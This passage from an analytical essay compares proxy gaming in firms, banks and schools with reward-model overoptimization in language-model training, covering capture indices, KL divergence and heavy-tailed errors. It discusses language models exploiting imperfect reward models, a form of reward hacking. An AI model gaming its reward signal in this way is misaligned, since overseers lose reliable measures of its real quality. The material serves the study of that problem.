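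Chinese menswear stores provide a cleaner test of effort, because their staff could hardly shift sales from one month to another. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied sales teams in 103 of these stores. Each team's monthly target was its sales in the same month of the previous year. A team that met the target got a small bonus, and its commission rate rose to 1.5 times the basic rate. The rate rose to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130% of the target and to double at 160%. On the last day of the month, teams sold more if one of these thresholds was within reach.

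Monthly team sales bunched at the level that earned a bonus, as standard theory predicts. Two higher levels brought a better pay rate but no bonus. The theory predicts that few teams would finish at those levels, because a team that finds it worthwhile to reach the better rate should want to keep selling. Yet sales bunched there too. Kuhn and Yu think the teams had adopted those levels as shared goals. The pay schedule therefore predicted where behavior would change, but the theory predicted the wrong pattern at two of the three levels.

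### Managers who understood the plan

Branch managers at a Polish retail bank had more room for gaming because they could set interest rates and influence loan sizes. In *Ability, Adverse Learning and Agency Costs*, Frank and Obloj (2009) followed the bank for 13 months after it introduced a new bonus plan, using records of more than 500,000 loans to first-time customers. On average, over 40% of a manager's monthly pay varied with performance.

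The bank wanted profitable new customers, and its main proxy was the number of loans made to them. Each branch had a monthly target for the amount of money lent. Once lending passed 80% of the target, the branch manager earned a bonus for each new loan, and the bonus per loan rose in steps until lending reached 130%. A manager who was behind therefore needed to lend a lot of money quickly. Beyond 130%, lending more money no longer raised the bonus per loan, so many small loans paid the manager more than a few large ones.

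Managers responded by offering lower interest rates when they were behind and shifting toward small loans as they moved through the plan. Some split a large loan among members of the same household, a practice they called "slicing".

To estimate the cost, Frank and Obloj needed to know how much customers would have borrowed at other interest rates. Managers in the same region charged different rates on the same day because they were at different points in their plans. Frank and Obloj used those differences to estimate demand, then calculated the most profitable rate. Actual profits were 12% below what that rate would have earned. This probably overstates the loss, since the bank was expanding and may have accepted low rates to win customers.

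They also estimated, more cautiously, that profits in the fourth week were 3% lower than they would have been at the rates of the first three weeks. Demand for loans rises late in the month, and the bank's executives discouraged discounts then, but managers cut their rates anyway. The true loss is probably larger, because managers gamed the plan all month. Both estimates are more systematic than Larkin's, which relied on partly subjective matching of customized deals. But both depend on the assumption that a branch's position in its plan doesn't reflect local demand, and a branch might be behind because fewer people wanted to borrow.

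Frank and Obloj also asked whether more capable managers were better for the bank. In a survey, managers predicted their next sales targets, which the bank set by a secret formula. Those who predicted well, and so evidently understood the plan better than most, made 11% more loans a day than the others. They lent only about 2% more money, and that difference could be due to chance. They also cost the bank two percentage points more of its potential profit on either estimate, and had slightly more bad loans. A master's degree made no difference. The published version, *Firm‐specific human capital, organizational incentives, and agency costs* (2014), also reports that managers with more firm-specific skill sold more loans and manipulated the terms more.

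So the abler managers were more productive but also gamed their targets, and in the 2009 analysis the gaming outweighed any benefit from their productivity. Cause and effect are uncertain because the survey took place after the 13 months, and some managers may have learned how the bank set targets by gaming them. The result also may not carry over to reward models, since Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit its proxy any faster than a smaller one.

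The targets themselves created another distortion. If strong sales this month raise next month's target, an extra sale is worth less to the manager than the bonus suggests. Frank and Obloj use a simple model in which the bank adds a share λ of any excess over the target to the next target. If b is the bonus and r is the rate at which a manager discounts the future, the real reward for an extra sale is

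b / (1 + λ/r)

If λ is 0.1 and r is 0.05 a month (values invented for illustration), the real reward is a third of b. A manager who sees this has reason to hold back once the branch is ahead. One manager told the researchers, "If I'm ahead I take it easy." This could happen even under a linear pay schedule, so a forecast based on the shape of one month's plan can miss it.

Over the 13 months, the share of profit lost grew by about four percentage points, while the pay plan stayed the same. Managers seem to have learned to exploit the plan faster than they learned to lend profitably. At Safelite, by contrast, the gain in output grew during the first year on piece rates, though some of that growth may reflect slower workers leaving.

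### Wells Fargo

In 2016, Wells Fargo, a large American bank, acknowledged that employees had opened up to two million checking and credit-card accounts without customers' permission, WSOC-TV reported. The employees were trying to meet sales goals, and some made up email addresses to enroll customers in online banking. For the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the board's independent directors had a law firm conduct 100 interviews and search more than 35 million documents. The directors traced the failure to an aggressive sales program combined with a decentralized management structure, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

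An account that nobody wanted counts toward the proxy but adds nothing to the goal, so the capture index for those accounts is at least 1. The case is good evidence that employees will fabricate results if the pressure is strong and the checks are weak. But we can't tell from the number of false accounts what share of the bank's growth was false, or whether slightly easier goals would have prevented most of the fraud. We also can't tell from one scandal how often such goals lead to fraud.

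### Is there a curve?

A comparison with the reward-model curves needs measurements of the goal at several incentive strengths, and none of the four main studies has them. Lazear compared two pay systems. The bank that Frank and Obloj studied used the same plan in every branch, and Oyer did not vary the incentive.

Larkin's data come closest. The commission at stake differed from deal to deal, so one could plot the size of the discount against it. That curve would show how gaming varied with the commission under a single plan, but it would leave out any extra effort the plan encouraged. It therefore couldn't show whether a plan with weaker incentives would have earned the company more.

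The Polish bank's curve is of a different kind because it shows change over time under a fixed pay plan. That resembles a training run, where the reward model is fixed and the language model gets better at exploiting it. However, Frank and Obloj measured profits against a theoretical maximum and had no data from before the plan began, so we can't tell whether the plan first raised profits and then lowered them, or how much of any gain was real.

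Economists can also simulate plans that no firm has tried. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes how Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra modeled each salesperson at a contact-lens manufacturer and found that removing quotas would raise profit by ending the gaming that quotas caused. The same approach could predict profits for a range of incentive strengths, but those predictions would come from a theory and so couldn't independently test one.

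Randomized experiments would be better, but only if they vary the financial incentive. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) randomized whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses before or after the sales, but kept the financial incentive the same.

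## Can pressure and damage be measured the same way in both settings?

Even an experiment that randomized bonus sizes would produce a curve with money on the horizontal axis, while Gao and colleagues plotted theirs against KL divergence. To compare the curves, we would need a common unit for pressure and another for damage. The unit for damage is easier to find, because damage in both settings depends on the gain in the proxy and the gain in the goal.

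### A capture index for Kentucky

The capture index is one minus the ratio of the goal's gain to the proxy's gain, so the two gains have to be on the same scale. Wang and colleagues therefore measured every reward model's scores against one pool of ordinary answers, in units of the standard deviation within that pool. They calculated the index only when the proxy had gained at least 0.25, because dividing by a smaller gain makes the result unstable. The index for their four pairings ended between 0.41 and 0.66.

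Lee and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate the same index for mathematics in Kentucky between 1992 and 1996, but they didn't calculate it themselves. The values below are new calculations from their data. Kentucky's results were percentages of students who reached the proficient level, which can be converted into gains in more than one way.

| Grade and scale | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Capture index |
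|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, percentage points | 9 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Grade 4, Cohen's h | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Grade 4, standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Grade 8, percentage points | 15 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Grade 8, Cohen's h | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Grade 8, standard deviations | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

Lee and colleagues used Cohen's h, a standard adjustment that gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. If scores follow a bell curve, the rows in standard deviations show how far the whole curve must have moved to put the extra students above the cutoff.

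Pass rates alone are a poor guide because they depend on where the passing score is set. If every student improves by 0.3 standard deviations, the pass rate rises by 12 points when half the students already passed, but by only 4 points when 5% did. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that comparisons of state tests with NAEP often mix real differences in trend with differences caused by the choice of passing score or scale. In Kentucky, the index barely changes between the two better scales, though the size of the gain changes a lot.

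Reading was worse, with an index a little above 1. According to Education Week (2008), NAEP reading scores fell slightly from 1992 to 1994 while state test scores rose steeply.

On either of the better scales, every Kentucky index is higher than the highest reward-model index. Even so, the data can't support the conclusion that a larger share of the gain was false in Kentucky's schools than in the language models.

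### What a single index hides

Part of the problem is that the index is imprecise. Kentucky's gains were statistically significant on the state test but not on NAEP. If the margin of error around the three-point NAEP gain in fourth grade includes zero, it must also include six, and a true gain of six points would lower the index to about 0.5. The fourth-grade data are therefore compatible with any index from about 0.5 to 1, and probably with a somewhat wider range. Maine's index is just as unstable. It is 0.92 for fourth grade and 0.53 for eighth, a larger difference than the one between Kentucky's average and the reward models' average.

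Small gains make this much worse. Reardon and colleagues found that state scores rose by 0.050 standard deviations between 2022 and 2024 while NAEP scores fell by 0.002, which gives an index of 1.04. If NAEP scores had risen by 0.018 instead, the index would be 0.64. Wang and colleagues would not have calculated an index for these data, because the gain in state scores is a fifth of the minimum proxy gain they require.

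The index also depends on the time span. Within one of the reward-model runs it rose from 0.07 to 0.39, so a single figure describes only one point in the run. Kentucky's own mathematics index for the fourth and fifth grades rose from 17.8 in 1992 to 41.8 in 1995, but only to 44.4 by 1998. Lee and colleagues had NAEP results for just two of those years, so nobody can tell whether the early part of the rise was more genuine than the rest. In reading, an index for the whole six years would be below 1 because of the later NAEP gain that Wise analyzed.

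A language model also improves only when someone trains it, whereas fourth-graders in one year may know more than fourth-graders four years earlier for reasons unrelated to the test. Suppose Kentucky's whole fourth-grade gain of 0.08 would have happened anyway and would have shown up equally on both tests. Then the state's program added 0.24 to the state score and nothing to learning, so the index is 1 instead of 0.75.

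The index also depends on which topics the audit covers. Koretz describes a test as a set of elements, each with one weight in the score and another in what people want to learn from the score. A subject might have ten equally important topics, six of which are on the state test. If students improve by half a standard deviation on those six and not at all on the others, an audit of all ten shows a gain of 0.3 and an index of 0.4. An audit of only the six tested topics shows a gain of 0.5 and an index of 0. Which audit is right depends on what the state wanted students to learn, which testing can't determine.

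Two tests can disagree even when little depends on either. Koretz reports that in Iowa in the 1970s, scores fell nearly twice as fast on one standardized test, taken in eighth grade, as on another that the same cohorts took a year later. If we call the first test the proxy and the second the audit, the index is about 0.5, higher than for two of the four reward-model pairings. He says differences this large were infrequent, but they could occur without any incentive, which is a good reason not to read much into an index of 0.5 from a single pair of tests.

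The gold reward has the opposite weakness, because it may resemble the proxy too closely. Wang and colleagues' two gold models come from larger relatives of their proxies' base models, and they trained the proxies on comparisons that the gold reward had labeled. The gold models' scores correlate at 0.925, but both models could make the same mistake as a proxy. The figures of 0.41 to 0.66 could therefore be too low, whereas Kentucky's could be too high if its students learned things that NAEP didn't test.

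Reardon and colleagues estimate the trend from both the state test and NAEP, treating neither as the truth. If Kentucky's true fourth-grade gain were halfway between its gains on the two tests, the index would be 0.375, lower than any of the reward models'.

### Why pressure has no common unit

The same formula for damage makes sense in both settings. Pressure is harder to compare, because bonuses and threats come before any change in behavior, while KL divergence measures how far behavior has changed afterward.

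A threat is harder to quantify than a bonus because its force depends on how likely people think it is. Kentucky's harshest penalty was for schools whose scores fell at least five points below their 1992 baseline. Education Week (1994) reported that the state would label them "schools in crisis", send in outsiders to run them and let their students leave. But the state had postponed this until 1996, and an official expected many schools to avoid sanctions. The large reading gains came before 1996. Koretz argues that what matters is whether educators feel substantial pressure, whatever the formal sanctions. If he is right, surveying teachers may be the only way to measure pressure in schools, and nobody has a method for converting survey answers to nats.

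A larger commission may change what a salesperson does, but doubling every score from a reward model often has no effect. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, which stays the same when all the scores double. Gao and colleagues think that rescaling the reward probably made no difference to their reinforcement-learning runs either, because their optimization algorithm adjusts for it. The size of the reward does matter when there is a KL penalty, because multiplying the reward by ten then has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength, β, by ten. A weaker penalty is therefore the closest equivalent to a bigger bonus in language-model training. The analogy is reasonable, but it gives no way to convert dollars into β.

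A KL divergence can be calculated for an organization, but the result depends on how finely its behavior is described. If a teacher who used to spend half of each week on tested topics now spends 80%, the divergence is 0.19 nats. Splitting that time into ordinary lessons, which fell from 40% to 20% of the week, and practice on old papers, which rose from 10% to 60%, gives 0.75 nats for the same change in behavior. A finer description can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its answers are strings of text with definite probabilities.

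Even for language models, KL divergence doesn't measure pressure consistently across methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. Suppose training leads a model to open every answer with a greeting that it used to write once in a thousand answers. This adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence but may not change the quality of the answers. A model can pick up habits like this during reinforcement learning, because each step changes the model that the previous step produced. Best-of-n adds no divergence this way, since it makes an answer more or less likely only on the basis of its score. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats.

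### Three optimizers and one proxy

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a paper from September 2026, works through an example small enough to check by hand. It compares three ways to optimize against a proxy, namely training a model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. The example involves no actual language model. It has five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
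|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is a good guide to the common outputs, but it scores d and e, which are rare and poor, above c, which is the best. The average true reward starts at 0.31 and the average proxy score at 0.30.

A simple formula represents each method. The one for training multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger λ means more pressure. Selection is ordinary best-of-n. The formula for prompts can only shift probability from a toward e, up to a limit. It can't favor c without favoring d and e even more, just as an instruction to "give more detail" might affect good and bad answers alike.

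The last column of the next table comes from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Method | KL divergence at a proxy score of 0.79 (nats) | True reward at that point | True reward at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-n | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Prompt | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last column mostly reflects how far the example pushed each method, so it isn't a reliable ranking of their safety, even though prompts look safest. The strongest setting for best-of-n, for instance, was 4,096 draws, where it almost always picks e. The two middle columns are more informative. There, all three methods have moved about equally far and have the same proxy score, but the prompt yields less true reward, so we could know the divergence and the proxy gain exactly and still be wrong about the true reward.

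The paper then changes the proxy's error so that output a, the most common and the worst, scores 0.90. A prompt with the same limits as before now cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.87. By the paper's formulas, this shift is only 0.44 nats, whereas a shift nearly three times as large doubled the true reward in the first case. The distance a method moves evidently matters less than whether the proxy is wrong in the direction it moves.

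KL divergence does put a ceiling on the damage, though not a very useful one. If M is the range of the proxy's possible errors, from its worst underestimate to its worst overestimate, the average error can grow by at most

M × √(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats, the ceiling on the growth in average error is a tenth of M. At 2 nats it is all of M, which the growth couldn't exceed anyway, so from there on the ceiling gives a developer no information. OpenAI's figure of 10 nats for reinforcement learning is far beyond that point.

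### The proxy's own gain as a scale

The gain in the proxy is a more promising measure of pressure, because every setting in this comparison has a proxy that the optimizer is trying to raise. Gao and colleagues found best-of-n and reinforcement learning much more alike on this scale, though not identical. Similarly, in the five-output example, best-of-n with 50 draws and training at the strongest setting both have a proxy score of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.40.

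Organizations may have more in common with the prompt than with the other two methods. Unlike the prompt, best-of-n and the training formula can raise or lower the chance of each output separately, according to its score. A school can take only a limited set of actions, such as adding practice sessions or dropping a topic, and each affects many students and questions at once.

Kentucky's fourth-grade mathematics gain was about 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores of a language model's answers follow a bell curve, drawing two answers and keeping the better one raises the average score by the same amount. On this scale, four years of reform in Kentucky would be equivalent to the weakest form of best-of-n, and a typical proxy should do little harm at that level. In the reward-model run that ended with an index of 0.39, the index was 0.07 at step 50. The proxy must already have gained at least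 0.25 by then, because Wang and colleagues don't calculate the index below that threshold. In Kentucky, the index was about 0.77 with a proxy gain of roughly the same order, so one curve can't pass through both points.

One possible reason is that a standard deviation means something different in each case. The spread among students comes from years of differences in teaching and home life, while the spread among a model's answers comes largely from the prompt and random sampling. Half a standard deviation is a large gain in mathematics for a child, but a language model can gain that much by writing a second answer and keeping the better one. The scales also differ among reward-model experiments. Gao and colleagues expressed their gold scores in standard deviations but scaled each proxy to make its predicted preferences as accurate as possible, so their horizontal axis differs from the one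 Wang and colleagues use.

The other difficulty is that things besides pressure can raise scores, so a gain in the proxy measures how far an organization has moved but not how much pressure it was under. Judged by proxy gain, the Indian teachers who earned bonuses would seem to have been under nearly twice as much pressure as the Kenyan teachers, although the rewards were of similar size and much of the Indian gain apparently came from better teaching.

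To draw even one organizational curve on this scale, researchers would need several groups of schools under incentives of different strengths, plus a group with none to subtract the improvement that would have happened anyway. Every student would take both the rewarded test and an unrewarded one, and both tests would need stable content and scoring throughout. The researchers would also need full scores instead of pass rates, with the standard deviation fixed before the incentives began. Reardon and colleagues' state and NAEP trends are the closest available data, but they lack a measure of how strong each state's incentives were, and many of the gains are probably too small for a stable index. Koretz notes that policymakers usually have no incentive to make studies of score inflation feasible.

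### Which comparisons are legitimate

Researchers can compare whether the goal rose, stalled or fell in each setting, because changing the units can't turn a gain into a loss. The theory that the goal must eventually fall can therefore be tested the same way in a school as in a training run, as long as someone keeps measuring the goal for long enough.

We can also compare orderings, which requires knowing only which of two incentives in the same setting was stronger and whether it did more damage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in an exploratory run with a loose KL penalty, and no more than 0.007 with two tighter ones. Kentucky and Maine offer a similar test, since Kentucky attached heavier consequences to its scores. Kentucky's index was higher than Maine's in eighth grade (0.84 against 0.53) but lower in fourth (0.75 against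 0.92). The first case gives some support to a theory in which stronger incentives always make a larger share of the gain false, and the second gives none.

The share has no units, so we can compare an index from a school with one from a language model if we know the time span and the audit behind each. The index can support a statement such as "most of the gain was false" or "almost none of it was". But a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between the two settings means very little, because Kentucky's figure varies considerably with reasonable changes in method.

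A shared curve would require a common measure of pressure. The coefficients a and b in Gao and colleagues' formulas are defined per unit of d, the square root of KL divergence, and no one has measured anything in a school or a firm that corresponds to d. Even if the formulas put the peak at 10 nats, we couldn't use that figure to predict when a school's test scores will stop reflecting what its students learn.

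## Does the statistics of selection predict when a proxy breaks down?

A theory can give optimization pressure the common unit it lacks by treating optimization as selection. Selection starts with a pool of candidates, such as answers from a language model or applicants for a job, and keeps only those with the highest proxy scores. Pressure is measured by the share of the pool that is kept, which has the same meaning for answers and applicants. Anyone who also knows how the proxy's errors vary across the pool can calculate how good the selected candidates will be before selecting them.

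### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. In regressional failure, the proxy contains noise, so high scores go partly to lucky candidates. In extremal failure, selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link. For example, an instrument that reads wind speed correctly in a breeze may read too low in a hurricane.

Causal failure happens when an intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. General test-taking skills are one reason students do well on two different tests, so a teacher who trains those skills probably weakens the correlation between the tests. In adversarial failure, other people with their own aims respond to the proxy. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

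Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failure. Causal and adversarial failure require somebody to change the system, so they are harder to forecast from data collected beforehand.

### Why noise alone can't make the goal fall

Suppose the proxy is the goal plus noise, M = G + N, where G and N are independent and both follow bell curves. The best forecast of G from M is then a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since the noise is unrelated to the goal, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(N). Each extra point on the proxy therefore brings an expected gain in the goal of

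Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real. Harder selection never changes that share or lowers the goal's value. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise of other shapes, as long as the noise stays within narrow limits. They conclude that the fall in their gold rewards must have come from noise that breaks these assumptions or from some other cause.

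Even here, the proxy becomes less informative as selection tightens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between proxy and goal among the survivors shrinks toward zero, though extremely slowly. The survivors' proxy scores are so similar that they barely help identify the best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome "benign" because the goal keeps rising. Goodhart's original statement, that a regularity collapses under pressure, can therefore be true of a proxy even when selecting on it still improves the goal.

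### When rare, large errors win

The outcome changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The table below gives new calculations for two cases like those that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze. In both, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and its correlation with the proxy is 0.96. The errors follow an exponential distribution in the first case and a power law in the second. Under this power law, errors above twice a given size are an eighth as common as errors above that size.

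| Share of candidates kept | Average goal, exponential errors | Average goal, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The power-law column falls because very high scores hardly distinguish between good and bad candidates. To score at least 3, the best possible candidate needs an error of at least 2 and the worst needs an error of at least 3, which is about 30% as likely. To score at least 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely. The average goal therefore eventually returns to 0.50, its value without selection. With exponential errors, the worst candidate's disadvantage is the same at every high score, so the average levels off.

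If the goal has a heavy tail too, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect whichever has the heavier tail, the goal or the error. When the goal's tail is heavier, a few candidates may be so much better than the rest that even large errors can't hide them, and the proxy then works better as selection tightens.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for proxies whose errors might have heavy tails. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This minimum share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

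The rule predicts the turning point poorly. For the power-law errors in the table, it puts the limit at keeping 30% of candidates, but the goal peaks when about 8% remain. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the rule puts the limit at one candidate in 256, but the harm starts at about one in four million. These predictions are poor because the correlation describes ordinary candidates, while the turning point depends on extreme ones.

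### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty gives no protection if the reward has a heavy tail. For any target average reward, however high, some model reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

A model can raise its average reward while changing very little if it very occasionally produces an enormous score. If the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, its average reward is 1.5. Changing the model so that its answers score above 100 one time in 100, instead of one time in a million, roughly doubles that average, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting model. Giving answers that score above 10,000 one time in 10,000 adds the same 1.5 points with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the starting rewards followed a bell curve with the same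 spread, that gain would require at least 1.5 nats.

If the enormous scores are errors, quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model ends up no better than it started and not necessarily worse. They also prove that loosening the penalty can raise quality without limit if the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit.

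The first theorem proves only that such models exist. Training might never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow. Best-of-n can't produce them, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, while the example multiplied the probability of answers scoring above 100 by ten thousand. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions, including many heavy-tailed ones but not power laws.

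Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 strings written by a language model with one of them. The scores roughly followed a bell curve in two of these three samples and were ambiguous in the third. They then searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the language model was so unlikely to write that string that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

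Heavy tails don't look like the reason quality fell in the overoptimization experiments, though two reward models are a small sample and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the other assumption, that errors are independent of quality, is wrong.

### Errors that depend on quality

A proxy can fail even when the scores of good and bad answers each follow a normal distribution, if its errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Of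 the answers that score above 1, 66% are correct. That share falls to 50% above 3, which is no better than picking at random, and to 7% above 5.

The proxy in this invented example rates correct answers higher on average, so a developer who checked it on typical answers would probably approve of it. But its scores for wrong answers are more spread out, which becomes a problem only under strong selection. Yano and Ishibashi derive a criterion for estimating when more draws will start to do harm, and report that real reward-model scores are consistent with it.

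Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out what happens when goal and error follow bell curves but are correlated. If the covariance between them is c, each extra point on the proxy brings an expected gain in the goal of

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(N) + 2c)

With Var(G) = 1 and Var(N) = 0.25, the gain is 0.8 points if c = 0. It drops to 0.71 if the proxy exaggerates differences in quality (c = 0.25) and rises to 1 if the proxy understates them (c = −0.25). The relationship is a straight line in every case, so this kind of correlation changes how much of the gain is real but can't produce a hump.

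They also studied a heavy-tailed case in which worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and it does so faster when the tail is lighter. With one setting of the tail, raising the proxy threshold tenfold divides the average goal by 100, and with a lighter tail it divides the average goal by 1,000. When errors are independent of the goal, a heavier tail is more harmful, so we can't predict from the heaviness of the tail alone whether a heavier tail would help or hurt.

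The harm from selecting on a proxy has no general limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have a slightly heavier tail for worse candidates. As selection tightens, the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without bound. Checking this proxy only for bias and typical accuracy would not reveal the problem.

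### How Gao and colleagues read their coefficients

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients in their formulas to two of the mechanisms. They found that proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL divergence. In best-of-n, the gold reward initially rises with d at rate a, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's rate and a as regressional failure. They attribute b mostly to extremal failure, in which the language model produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

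This interpretation fits several results. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which would mean they handle unfamiliar answers better. In the formula for repeated rounds of training, a fresh reward model reduces the damage from b but doesn't change a, as one would expect if new data can make answers familiar but can't remove noise. The interpretation also explains why the turning point is hard to predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise is visible in existing data, but a breakdown outside the range of that data may come with little warning.

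However, Gao and colleagues fitted a and b to gold-reward curves and did not measure noise or unfamiliarity separately. The two may also be hard to separate. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments, a change that included randomly flipping a quarter of the labels made quality fall under heavy optimization. Noise in the scores alone could not do this, but a reward model trained on noisy labels makes systematic mistakes that a language model can exploit.

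### Where the goal turns down in reinforcement learning

A hump can occur without noise or unfamiliar cases. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simple simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time. They describe each possible behavior by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the possible behaviors form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction through this solid, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree.

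An invented example with two actions shows how the goal score can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. An agent can take up to ten steps. Each step of action A adds 3 points to the proxy and 1 to the goal, and each step of action B adds 2 points to both. Training adds A and B in a ratio of three to two, because that raises the proxy fastest. After six steps of A and four of B, the proxy is at 26 and the goal at 14. The agent has no steps left, so training can only raise the proxy further by replacing B with A. With ten steps of A, the proxy reaches 30 and the goal falls to 10.

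Performance on the goal began to fall when training hit a limit and had to change direction. Each further limit forces another change of direction, which may be bad for the goal. This risk is smaller if the proxy and goal point in similar directions.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by optimizing randomly chosen proxies in four kinds of small worlds, which gave 30,400 results. The goal fell from its peak in 19.3% of them. That rate depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't a base rate for other settings. But it does show that the goal doesn't have to fall, even when a misaligned proxy is optimized as hard as possible.

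Their theory also gives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the goal. If the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training is safe as long as each unit of movement raises the proxy by more than sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, that threshold is 1.8. Each unit of movement raises the proxy by 3.6 points at first but by only 0.7 after the steps run out, so the rule stops training exactly at the corner. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the goal, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type of world, because it guards against every goal within the angle θ and most of those goals would have kept improving.

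This comes closer than the theorems about tails to predicting a turning point. But a developer needs an upper limit on θ to use it, and the guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds that limit. The worlds were also small enough to solve almost exactly, which is impossible for a language model's answers.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify before a very capable agent could safely maximize a proxy. They imagine a vast number of possible outcomes, nearly all of them bad, and an agent that can reach only some of them. The designer doesn't know which ones. They prove that the proxy must carry at least

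(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the required performance is above what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/p arises because the designer needs backup plans, in case the first good outcome turns out to be unreachable.

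If an arbitrary reward scores 0.001 and safety requires 0.5, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A judge's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons. That is about 13 times the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used to test their law of data and pressure.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, describing one safe course of events might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. These are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models work only because similar answers tend to have similar value. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with identical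 value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If an agent can usually reach at least one outcome in a good group, the requirement is much smaller.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information lets some proxy improve on the starting point if the pressure is low enough. This fits the early rise in the reward-model curves, but the theorem doesn't give the right level of pressure.

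### What would we have to know about a test or a record?

To forecast a proxy's breakdown in a school or an agency, someone would need to know how the proxy's errors are distributed at each level of the goal, especially among the highest scorers. They would also need to know how the goal varies and how selective the incentive is.

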